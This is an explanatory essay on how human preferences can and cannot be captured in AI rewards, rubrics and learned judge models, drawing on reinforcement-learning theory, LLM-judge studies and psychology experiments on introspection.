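Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the prize when they name a price, because both are in dollars, and more attention to the odds when they choose. If the editor gives Ferry a higher mark out of ten but picks Lighthouse when she sees them together, the assistant has two rankings and no obvious reason to call either the real one. The reversals don't show that every preference changes with the way the question is asked, since people who prefer £10 to £5 will say so however anyone asks.

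### What a reward can't express

Most reinforcement learning theory uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected total of these rewards. The "reward hypothesis", associated with computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that maximising such a total can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a goal must be like for that to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions), including gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

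- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin that pays an apple or chocolate to an identical coin that pays a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if you rank an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
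- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are the standard ones for maximising expected utility, and they already guarantee a score for whole histories. The fifth lets that score be split into rewards for single steps. The person choosing between law and music fails the first condition, unless the two options are comparable and the person just doesn't know how they compare.

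In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours that may contain ties, and a similar ranking of the paths an agent might take. They prove that some tasks of each kind have no suitable reward, assuming a finite environment, fixed rules of behaviour without randomness, and a reward that can't depend on the past. One example is telling a robot on a grid to pick any direction and keep to it.

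Some preferences can't be captured by adding up a separate reward for each part of a whole. Suppose a magazine issue has two slots, and the editor wants exactly one sea story per issue, in either slot. In the opening slot, a sea story earns 3 and a land story earns 1. In the closing slot, a sea story earns 2 and a land story earns 4. The two acceptable issues score 3 + 4 = 7 and 1 + 2 = 3, while the two unacceptable ones score 3 + 2 = 5 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both pairs total 10 because each pair uses all four rewards once. Changing the rewards changes both totals equally, so the acceptable issues can never both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

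Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a task in a given finite environment or reports that none exists. They tested it on random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Rewards were harder to find when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a single reward can replace several. They require it to rank all possible policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best. They prove that if any single Markov reward works, a weighted sum of the original rewards works too. Suppose a magazine editor scores each policy on how well it serves old readers and new readers, and judges it by the lower score. If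 one policy scores 5 and 5, another 9 and 1, and a third 1 and 9, she prefers the first. A weighted sum can rank it above the second only if new readers get more weight, and above the third only if old readers do, so no weights can match her preferences. The same problem arises if she puts one group strictly first and uses the other only to break ties.

Skalse and Abate extend the argument to attitudes to risk. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a 50% chance of 11, worth 5.5 on average, to a certain 5, but many people would take the 5. Economists model this caution by making each extra unit of the total worth less than the last. The value of the next unit then depends on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward can't account for. Skalse and Abate show that tasks defined by what an agent could do typically have no Markov reward either. An example is "You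 should always be able to return to the start", which concerns paths the agent may never take.

These theorems matter most for agents that receive a reward at every step. A judge model that reads a whole issue can give it 1 if it has exactly one sea story and 0 otherwise, which solves the problem of the two slots. Skalse and Abate also note that a Markov reward can always express a task that consists only of getting one particular fixed, non-random behaviour. But even a judge that reads the whole issue can't use numbers to represent two issues that the editor doesn't rank.

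### Aiming at something other than a preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues criticise the common assumptions that human values are preferences, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that an AI system is safe if it does the same on their behalf. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of values such as kindness or fairness, and that people construct preferences from values that may not be measurable on a common scale. They also deny that rationality requires maximising expected utility.

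They recommend models of people that allow for limited thinking and incomplete preferences. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. At the magazine, a model would try to be a good editorial assistant. It would read every submission fairly, point out what the editor may have missed and leave close decisions to her, rather than try to maximise a score for her taste.

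This is a sensible way to avoid scoring everything, but it moves some of the difficulty elsewhere. "Read every submission fairly" also needs interpreting, and two duties of a good assistant can conflict in ways nobody foresaw. Someone still has to judge whether the assistant did its job well.

### Several scores in place of one

Defenders of scoring can answer incompleteness more modestly by using several scores at once. Robert Aumann studied expected utility without completeness in 1962. In *Expected Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent a preference that meets the other standard conditions. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. Two functions are enough to represent the choice of careers.

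| Career | Valuing security | Valuing art |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Law with a pay rise | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Music | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The pay rise improves law on both scores, but law doesn't beat music on both, with or without it. A single score could not reproduce this pattern. For the magazine, a set of scores would produce a shortlist of the stories that no other story beats on every score, and the editor would choose from it. However, a set of scores can't represent circular preferences, because the preferences it yields are still transitive.

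Incomplete preferences can also lead to bad trades. Someone might give up law with the pay rise for music, since music is no worse, and then give up music for law at the old salary, since that is no worse than music. They end up in the career they started with, but at lower pay. They can avoid this by remembering what they have turned down and refusing anything worse.

Another reply keeps a single score and adds chance. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed score plus a random amount that changes from one choice to the next. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train preference models is one example. Such a model handles some inconsistency well, but if the editor picks the ghost story half the time and the comic one half the time, it gives them equal scores whether she thinks they're equally good, can't compare them or is tossing a coin.

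The most practical reply is correct that somebody has to choose, since the page can't stay blank, but a choice need not reveal a preference. If the editor prints the ghost story only because she has to print something, an assistant who records that she found it better is recording a preference she didn't have, and a model trained on the record will learn it.

### How language models handle a missing comparison

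Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking determines the answer when each item in one bundle can be paired with a different item in the other that ranks at least as high. But if the editor ranks Lighthouse above Ferry, Ferry above Orchard and Orchard above a fourth story, Mill, nobody can infer from that ranking whether she would prefer the pair Lighthouse and Mill or the pair Ferry and Orchard.

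The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind for complete rankings of 50 items.

| Model | Correct when the ranking settles it | Says it can't tell when the ranking doesn't | Picks the bundle with the top item when the ranking doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 17 | 83 |

The models' answers usually relied on the unstated assumption that the bundle with the best single item wins, even when the other bundle contained more than 20 items. When the models were allowed to write code, their programs relied on the same assumption.

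Letting the models decline to choose helped on some questions and hurt on others. In another test, the models saw a list of comparisons between items and had to say which of two items the person preferred. When the comparisons didn't connect the two items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never said so in free text, but it chose "not enough information" almost every time that option was listed. When a long chain of comparisons did connect them, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33% once it had that option.

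All four models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The test also measures how models handle missing information, which is different from a person having no preference. Still, a judge that makes up an answer when the stated preferences don't supply one is likely to do the same when no preference exists.

### Whether a model has one ranking of its own

The judge's own choices may not come from a single ranking either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare jokes, people in a driving dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. They gave the models every pair from each task's 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

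If one ranking plus independent random noise explained the choices, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this condition too often for chance to explain, and they still did so when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS-20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

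Chawla and colleagues suggest that several consistent rankings take turns. Suppose a judge uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Their model gives the probability of choosing i over j as

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

where πₖ is how often ranking k is in use, θᵢₖ is the score it gives item i, and αₖ is how often the judge simply picks at random. With up to five rankings, this formula predicted choices on pairs it had not seen as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for the driving dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

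The paper calls the result a "parliament of thoughts", but a model whose answers fit several rankings may not have several sets of values. Half-lives have one correct order, yet it still took the equivalent of more than four rankings to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which looks like confusion. The researchers also can't rule out that the noise in different comparisons is correlated, and nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings exist inside the models. For the driving dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe the answers of Gemma 4 31B, a newer model. Human choices split into three rankings, used 59%, 26% and 15% of the time, but those choices came from many people, so they don't show that any one person has three rankings.

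### When the answer is "neither"

An interviewer should accept "neither" as an answer and then find out what it means. The editor may think the two stories equally good, be unable to compare them, or need to reread one. A small improvement to one story can help tell these apart. If the assistant fixes a clumsy sentence in the ghost story and she now prefers it, the stories were probably close to equal. If she still can't choose, the assistant should record that she has no ranking for this pair, not a tie or a win for whichever story she prints.

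A judge model needs the same option, but it may not use it well. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on invented cases in which two patients need the only available kidney. When they could flip a coin, people did so far more often than any of the models. The models still rarely declined to choose between the patients when the researchers replaced the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", although the wording made some difference for two of the models.

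Training on human decisions made four smaller models flip the coin more often, but often in the wrong cases. The researchers trained the models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next ten. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. This may be partly because people differ, and each model had to predict all of them. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match how often people give each answer, instead of rewarding only one correct answer.

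Until judges do this better, the assistant should test his judge on two sets of pairs, one that the editor has ranked confidently and one that she has said she can't rank. Counting only how often the judge answers "neither" would miss the problem in the kidney study, where the models learned to decline to choose but didn't learn when to do it. For pairs the editor can't rank, the judge should return both stories with the main reasons for each and leave the decision to her. If a program has to decide without her, it can choose at random, as long as it records that it did and nobody later trains a model on the result as though it were her preference.

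## How much of a preference written criteria leave out

The magazine's assistant could keep improving his list of criteria without learning how much of the editor's judgement it misses. To find out, he needs something to compare it with, such as a model trained on her past decisions. If the list predicts her next hundred decisions as well as the model does, he has little reason to abandon written criteria. If the model does much better, that supports training on her choices instead.

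Spangher and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in a preprint. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They divide it into 42 tasks, such as predicting which stories readers will vote for or which papers will win a prize. The judgements are decisions people had already made for their own purposes. Some come from gatekeepers who accept or reject each text, some from experts who pick a few winners from a large pool, and some from crowds who vote, cite or follow. The researchers preferred these to survey answers because people under observation tend to fall back on preferences they can state.

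### Three predictors of the same choice

The first predictor uses only programs, which can check, for example, whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The second adds written criteria that a judge model scores, such as whether every step in a mathematical argument follows from the last. In both cases, another model learns from past choices how to combine the scores. The third predictor, called the full model, is a small language model (Llama-3.1-8B) that reads the text and learns from the choices directly. The researchers trained one version on the text alone and another on the text plus the criterion scores, and use the result of whichever did better.

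The verifiability gap is how much better the second predictor performs than the first, and the articulability gap is how much better the full model performs than the second predictor. The researchers measure both gaps in AUC, as Gangloff did for theorems. They were able to measure the articulability gap on 28 of the tasks.

The comparison is only fair if the written criteria are good. To find good criteria, the researchers had a language model read examples of chosen and unchosen texts, propose criteria that might separate them, look at the cases those criteria got wrong, and propose more. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. A language model then reworded each criterion until the judge applied it reliably. To check the wording, the researchers tested whether separate runs of the judge gave the same marks and whether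 a model could work out the criterion from the marks alone.

### Estimating the value of missing criteria

No search finds everything, so Spangher and colleagues estimate the value of what theirs missed with capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If nearly every butterfly in today's net belongs to a species already in the collection, there are probably few species left to find. Here the species are criteria, and the missing ones are worth at most

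G · μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the AUC that the search has gained so far and μ is the share of proposals in the last round that were new. For upvoted stories, the search gained 0.015 and 36.7% of the last proposals were new. The bound is 0.015 × 0.367/0.633, or about 0.009.

The bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. To test it, the researchers stopped their searches early at 30 different points and compared the bound with what the remaining rounds gained. According to a footnote in the paper, the bound held at all 30 points, but the detailed results in the appendix show it holding at only 18. It held more often after the third round, at 13 of 16 points.

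A second check casts more doubt on the bound. When the researchers added criteria found by three other published methods, the AUC for upvoted stories rose by 0.038, about four times the maximum the bound implied. Gains exceeded the bound on ten of 13 tasks. The bound therefore estimates what more of the same search would find, but is little help in predicting what someone with a different approach might write down.

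### Upvoted stories

The task is to predict which stories readers upvoted on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where one person posts a premise and others write stories for it. The programs check features such as paragraphing and whether the action builds. The most useful written criteria include three that a magazine editor might have written: deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that holds when someone reads the story aloud, and small tensions that keep the reader going.

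| Predictor | AUC | Above guessing | Share of the full model's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.109 | 37% |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 | 0.165 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.292 | 100% |

Given one upvoted story and one that was not, the written criteria pick the upvoted one about two times in three, and the full model does so about four times in five. The full model's AUC is 0.792 and guessing gives 0.5, so the signal anyone has recovered so far is 0.292. The written criteria account for 0.165 of that, or 57%. Adding the criteria from the other methods and the allowance for missing criteria raises the AUC to 0.712 and the share to 73%.

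These are shares of what the full model could find, which may be much less than people know. Academic conferences offer a way to check this, because several people review each paper. The average score from half of a paper's reviewers predicts acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model.

### Which fields have the largest gaps

For the median task in each field, written criteria capture at least 85% of the recoverable signal in software, mathematics, journalism and law. They capture about 85% in humour, 66% in fiction and 61% in academic peer review. Individual tasks vary more than the fields do.

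| Task | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Share carried by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Accepted conference papers | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Upvoted mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvoted jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Public comments that got a response from regulators | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
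| Upvoted programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |

The result for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the strongest criteria was whether a joke misdirects the reader before a reveal, as comedy teachers say it should. But the strongest was how likely the joke is to spread. That comes close to asking the judge model whether people will like the joke, so part of the 85% may come from the judge's own unstated taste rather than from the written criterion.

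Developers rely on programs to supply rewards most often in mathematics and software, yet written criteria don't fully capture preferences in either field. The articulability gap reaches 26% of the recoverable signal on one mathematics task and 28% on one software task, although the full model for the software task is provisional. Correctness checks hardly predict which mathematics answer the asker will accept, with an AUC of 0.55 at most. Askers also care whether an argument is brief and clear, which a judge model can assess but a program cannot.

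In Spangher and colleagues' results, the size of the gap seems to depend more on what people are judging than on how much specialised vocabulary a field uses. Mathematics, for example, is full of specialised vocabulary but has small gaps. The gap averages 30% of the signal when people judge a whole work, such as a paper, a story or a joke, and 13% when they judge an answer or a contribution to something that already exists. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new fields.

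### Crowds, experts and mixed communities

Experts' selections are easier to put into criteria than crowds' votes. The median AUC gap between the full model and written criteria is 0.022 for expert selections and 0.047 for community votes, and votes have the larger gap in all six fields that allow the comparison. The difference is large in fiction, where written criteria do as well as the full model on the Wigleaf Top 50, a selection of very short stories. But the full model's AUC on Wigleaf is only 0.593, which leaves little room for a gap. Experts often have to defend their selections, which may push them towards reasons they can state.

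The gap also grows with the number of people behind each decision, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge but only weakly supports it, because the number of people mostly depends on the kind of decision. One asker accepts an answer, about four reviewers read a paper, and a crowd votes on a joke. The features of the decision process that the researchers examined explain only about 15% of the variation between tasks.

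A crowd can also produce a gap by mixing people who want different things. One task covers posts that moderators removed from four Reddit forums with long posts, including r/books and r/nosleep. With a single set of weights for all four forums, the written criteria reached 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. With separate weights for each forum, the same criteria and judge reached 0.696 to 0.837. Most of what had looked inexpressible was disagreement between forums about which criteria matter. A publisher who pooled the decisions of four editors could likewise mistake their disagreements for preferences that can't be written down.

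This doesn't explain the other large gaps, however. The researchers fitted separate weights for subfields in eight more tasks, including upvoted stories and all three peer-review tasks, and the gaps stayed the same size or grew.

### Whether a better list would close the gap

The simplest rival explanation is that the search missed some criteria. Increasing the list for stories from 8 criteria to 144 raised its AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. That plateau is not conclusive, because other methods then raised the AUC to 0.703. Across 13 tasks, adding those criteria and allowing for missing ones cut the average gap from 38% of the signal to 21%, and closed it on two tasks. So missing criteria account for a good part of the original gap but probably not all of it. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, so the best a person could do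 is unknown.

Poor application of good criteria by the judge model is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Replacing the judge with models from other families only lowered the results, and combining seven judges added no more than 0.005. Rewording the criteria to suit each judge helped most on conference papers, by up to 0.05, but the best result there was still 0.694, against the full model's 0.777. These results don't rule out a weak judge as the explanation, because the strongest other judge was Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, and more capable judges tended to get better results with the same criteria.

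The method of combining the scores is easier to rule out as the cause of the gap, because several different methods gave almost the same results. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the full model's ranking of stories from the criterion scores, but succeeded only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The part they couldn't reconstruct accounts for 85% of the gap. The full model's ranking therefore reflects something in the stories that the scores don't contain.

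The researchers also asked the same judge model directly, without a rubric, whether people would choose a text. On citations, this scored 0.835, well above the written criteria. Combining it with the criteria raised the score to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. A language model may therefore already capture most of what the criteria omit, but the researchers could not rule out that it had memorized which papers became famous. On stories, asking directly scored 0.607, below the criteria.

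### Describing a story in sixty words

A model trained on 60-word descriptions of the stories kept 77% of the advantage that a model trained on the full stories had over the written criteria, which changes what the articulability gap seems to mean. A judge model wrote the descriptions without seeing the votes or the criteria. With about 77,000 examples, the model trained on descriptions reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for the model trained on the same number of full stories and 0.665 for the written criteria.

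The descriptions might have revealed which stories were better by praising them, so in a smaller test a model rewrote them as flat plot summaries with no evaluative language. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.746 to 0.741. The descriptions of upvoted stories differed from the others in content. For example, a comic twist or subversion appeared in 41% of them and 31% of the others.

A prose description of a story can therefore convey most of what the list left out. Nobody had written down how those things add up to a preference, so the model had to learn that from the votes. The editor may be in the same position with Lighthouse. She could describe the story accurately in a paragraph and still have no rule for getting from the description to her choice.

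Two people who read 50 texts with large gaps from each task also found features they could name, often clear writing, a twist or a novel idea. These features are hard to explain further, and judging novelty also takes some knowledge of what other people have written. A model trained on thousands of stories has that knowledge, while a judge with one story and a list of criteria has to rely on its general training.

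### Popularity, timing and fashion

The full model may also have learned cues that predict votes but have little to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues searched for these cues as carefully as for criteria. In one test, they scrambled the words of each text. If a supposed measure of pacing still separates upvoted stories from the rest after scrambling, it must be measuring something else, such as length or vocabulary. For stories, they listed 70 suspect cues and subtracted their influence from the full model's scores. The model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still higher than that of the written criteria.

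After this correction, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of 13 tasks. The researchers regard the other ten as uninformative because the correction also removes genuine quality. Longer stories might be better, and one of the 70 cues was short, broken paragraphs, which some readers may like. This objection is fair, but spurious cues could still explain the full model's original lead in those ten tasks.

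Timing seriously confounds the results for the stories themselves. When a story was posted and how early it appeared in its thread predict upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, which is better than the full model does from reading the story. Correcting for timing reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. A milder correction, which compares only stories from similar positions in their threads, left gaps of 0.057 to 0.089. A real gap probably remains, but the 57% figure overstates how much of readers' taste the criteria miss.

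The part of a preference that written criteria leave out changes with fashion in some tasks but not in others. When the researchers trained the full model only on jokes from 2018 and earlier, its lead over the criteria on jokes from the next two years fell from 0.060 to 0.007, because what it had learned beyond the criteria had gone out of date. In the same experiment on conference acceptances, the lead fell only from 0.156 to 0.144.

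Citations depend on what else people are publishing. The researchers also gave the criteria-based predictor a measure of how well the most similar papers in the training data had done. This closed 46% of the gap without adding any criterion about the paper itself.

### What the gap costs when someone has to choose

Selection regret compares predictors by the text they rank first, which matters more to an editor with room for one story than how they rank every pair. The researchers take groups of competing texts, such as answers to the same question, and find the text each predictor ranks first. The regret is the share of groups in which the full model's top text is one that people chose, minus the same share for the written criteria. If the full model succeeds in 60 groups out of 100 and the written criteria succeed in 50, the regret is 0.10.

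| Task | Selection regret | When the two disagree, odds that people chose the full model's pick |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 0.171 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Accepted conference papers | 0.109 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 0.067 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Papers chosen for a spotlight or talk | 0.065 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Upvoted stories | 0.061 | 1.5 to 1 |

Someone who used written criteria to find the paper in each group that will attract the most citations would miss it in about 17 more of every 100 groups than someone who used the full model. For stories, the difference is about six groups in every 100. Regret was positive in 13 of the 16 tasks where the researchers could measure it.

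A small articulability gap doesn't guarantee a small regret, because regret also depends on how close the leading candidates are. Accepted mathematics answers, for example, have a smaller gap than upvoted ones but a much larger regret (0.067 against 0.014). The measure also reflects any problems with the choices themselves. A model that spots fashionable topics will do well at picking highly cited papers, but a funder looking for neglected research might prefer the written criteria.

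### What other studies find

*LitBench* (2025) supports the view that training on choices helps with fiction. It reports that models trained on Reddit users' preferences between stories judge such stories better than language models without this training, including larger ones. But on newly generated stories, the trained model and human readers still disagreed about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper suggests rubric-based feedback as one way to improve. Its evidence overlaps with that from the story task above, since both rely on Reddit users' taste.

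Results on WritingPreferenceBench, a set of comparisons between pieces of writing in eight genres, seem to conflict with this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives average scores of 46.8% and 53.1% for two Skywork reward models trained on people's choices. Three general language models acting as judges scored between 56.6% and 61.0%. On fiction alone, one of the Skywork models scored 33.9%, well below chance.

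The most likely explanation is that the choices have to come from the right people. Skywork learned mostly from choices between chatbot answers, while the *LitBench* models learned from choices made by readers of stories. If so, the assistant would gain from training a model on his own editor's decisions, but he shouldn't expect much from one trained on chatbot users' choices.

The quality of the criteria also matters. In *C2* (2026), a judge that reasons about two answers before choosing one became less accurate when it also wrote and used its own rubrics. Rubrics from a model four times its size worked much better, and a judge trained with the paper's own method matched that result without the larger model's help. These tests cover chat, factual accuracy and reasoning more than taste, but they show that a poor result for one set of rubrics may be due more to who wrote them than to the use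 of rubrics in general.

### What would settle the matter

The strongest objection to the measured gap is that no expert tried to close it. In a better test, working editors would write the criteria, study the cases where the full model beats their list, and revise it until they ran out of ideas. The researchers would then test the finished list on later decisions that neither the editors nor the model had seen.

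The choices would also need to be cleaner than upvotes. Readers could see stories in random order, with no vote counts, so that stories posted early would have no advantage. Several people would judge each story, and some would judge it twice, to separate shared taste from personal taste and from noise. Spangher and colleagues had repeated judgements of this kind only for peer review. They also need more data to learn how well the full model can perform, because on stories it was still improving when the training data ran out. More data might therefore widen the gap that better criteria would narrow.

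Finally, both people and a current frontier model should apply the list of criteria. If experienced readers close the gap using the same criteria a judge model failed with, the criteria were adequate and the model applied them poorly. If neither closes it, the case for training on choices becomes much stronger. People may also apply written rules inconsistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when applying one written code to identical conditions. Adding rules did not reduce the disagreement, but having inspectors review one another's work did.

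## Whether questioning reveals a preference or changes it

Spangher and colleagues studied choices people had made before any researcher approached them, so the research couldn't have influenced those choices. An interviewer's questions, however, may change the preferences they are meant to reveal. When the assistant asks the editor why she prefers Lighthouse to Ferry, she may give reasons that had nothing to do with her choice. If she then starts choosing by those reasons, the assistant will have recorded a preference she didn't have before the interview.

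### Whether people know their own reasons

The classic evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered.

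In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the relevant pairs raised the rate of answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, and are right only when the real cause is also plausible. They admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

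More recent evidence suggests that people know more about how they choose than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films described by nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with weights inferred from the choices, on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated that person's weights less accurately, which suggests that people knew something about their own thinking that the choices didn't reveal. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, but excluding them lowered the average correlations only slightly.

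Both results can be right. Morris and colleagues gave their participants a list of everything that varied between the options, whereas people choosing stockings would not think to list being on the far right as a reason. The editor may therefore know quite well how much endings matter to her without realising that she prefers whatever she reads last.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

A wrong explanation would do little harm if it didn't affect later choices. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) tested for such an effect with 49 students and five strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters (a correlation of 0.11) than students who wrote about something else (0.55).

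In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of a control group. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. Having the editor mark every story against a long rubric may therefore make the stories seem more alike to the editor.

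But someone who disagrees with expert tasters isn't necessarily wrong about which jam they like. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) make this point themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, so they measured whether people were happy with their choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one to take home. About 25 days later, the researchers phoned to ask whether the poster was on the wall, how much the owner liked it and what she would sell it for. In the table, a satisfaction score of 0 is roughly average for the study.

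| | Control group | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction, everyone | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Later satisfaction, little education in art | +0.21 | −0.54 |
| Later satisfaction, more education in art | +0.14 | −0.02 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat than what is good about a Monet. On their account, women who gave reasons adopted the view those reasons implied, then returned to their usual taste once they had forgotten the reasons. This fits the finding that women who gave reasons and control women liked their chosen posters about equally when they chose them. It fits less well with the finding that women who gave reasons but still took an art poster were also less satisfied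 than control women who took one (−0.10 against +0.23), although giving reasons had presumably not changed their choice. Those groups are small, however, and which group a woman fell into depended partly on the poster she chose.

The harm seems to mainly affect people who know little about the subject, though the study was too small to establish that. If so, an interview is less likely to harm an editor with ten years' experience than a reader who has just discovered ghost stories. Wilson and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who focused on their feelings without explaining them did not change their attitudes in this way. Asking the editor for a verdict on an invented story should therefore be safer than asking her to explain her verdict.

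### How well these findings have held up

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, which draws on a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, makes two objections to the jam study. Students may have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written, because they thought the researchers would check. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have mixed up the tastes. Five students in an early version explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

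Neither objection works well against the poster study. The women could see the posters while they wrote, knew they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and chose their posters unobserved. But this is still one small study of women at one university.

A related claim, that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after careful thought, has failed to replicate. In an early study by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a distraction, compared with 25% after deliberating. A later experiment by other researchers, with almost 400 people, found that about 60% chose the best option either way. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reports Newell and Shanks's broader claim that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgement doesn't replicate. That is a reason to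 be cautious about the older experiments in general, but the later experiment didn't ask anyone to explain a preference, so it doesn't count against the jam and poster results.

### What GATE's check can and can't show

Li and colleagues found no sign that GATE's interviews changed people's judgements. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had been interviewed with the share among people who had written a description of their preferences, and the two were close.

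Equal shares of "yes" answers can hide many changes of mind. Suppose 10 of 25 people think a particular theft of bread is acceptable, and the interview leads five of them to reject it and five of the others to accept it. The share of "yes" answers is still 40%, although 10 of the 25 have changed their minds. GATE's participants judged each test case only once, after the interview or the writing, so nobody could count such changes. The groups were also small, and with 25 people, chance alone can easily move the share of "yes" answers by ten percentage points.

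Another problem is that members of the comparison group had described their preferences in writing, much as Wilson and colleagues asked their poster group to do. If writing and answering questions both shift people's preferences in the same direction, the two groups will still match.

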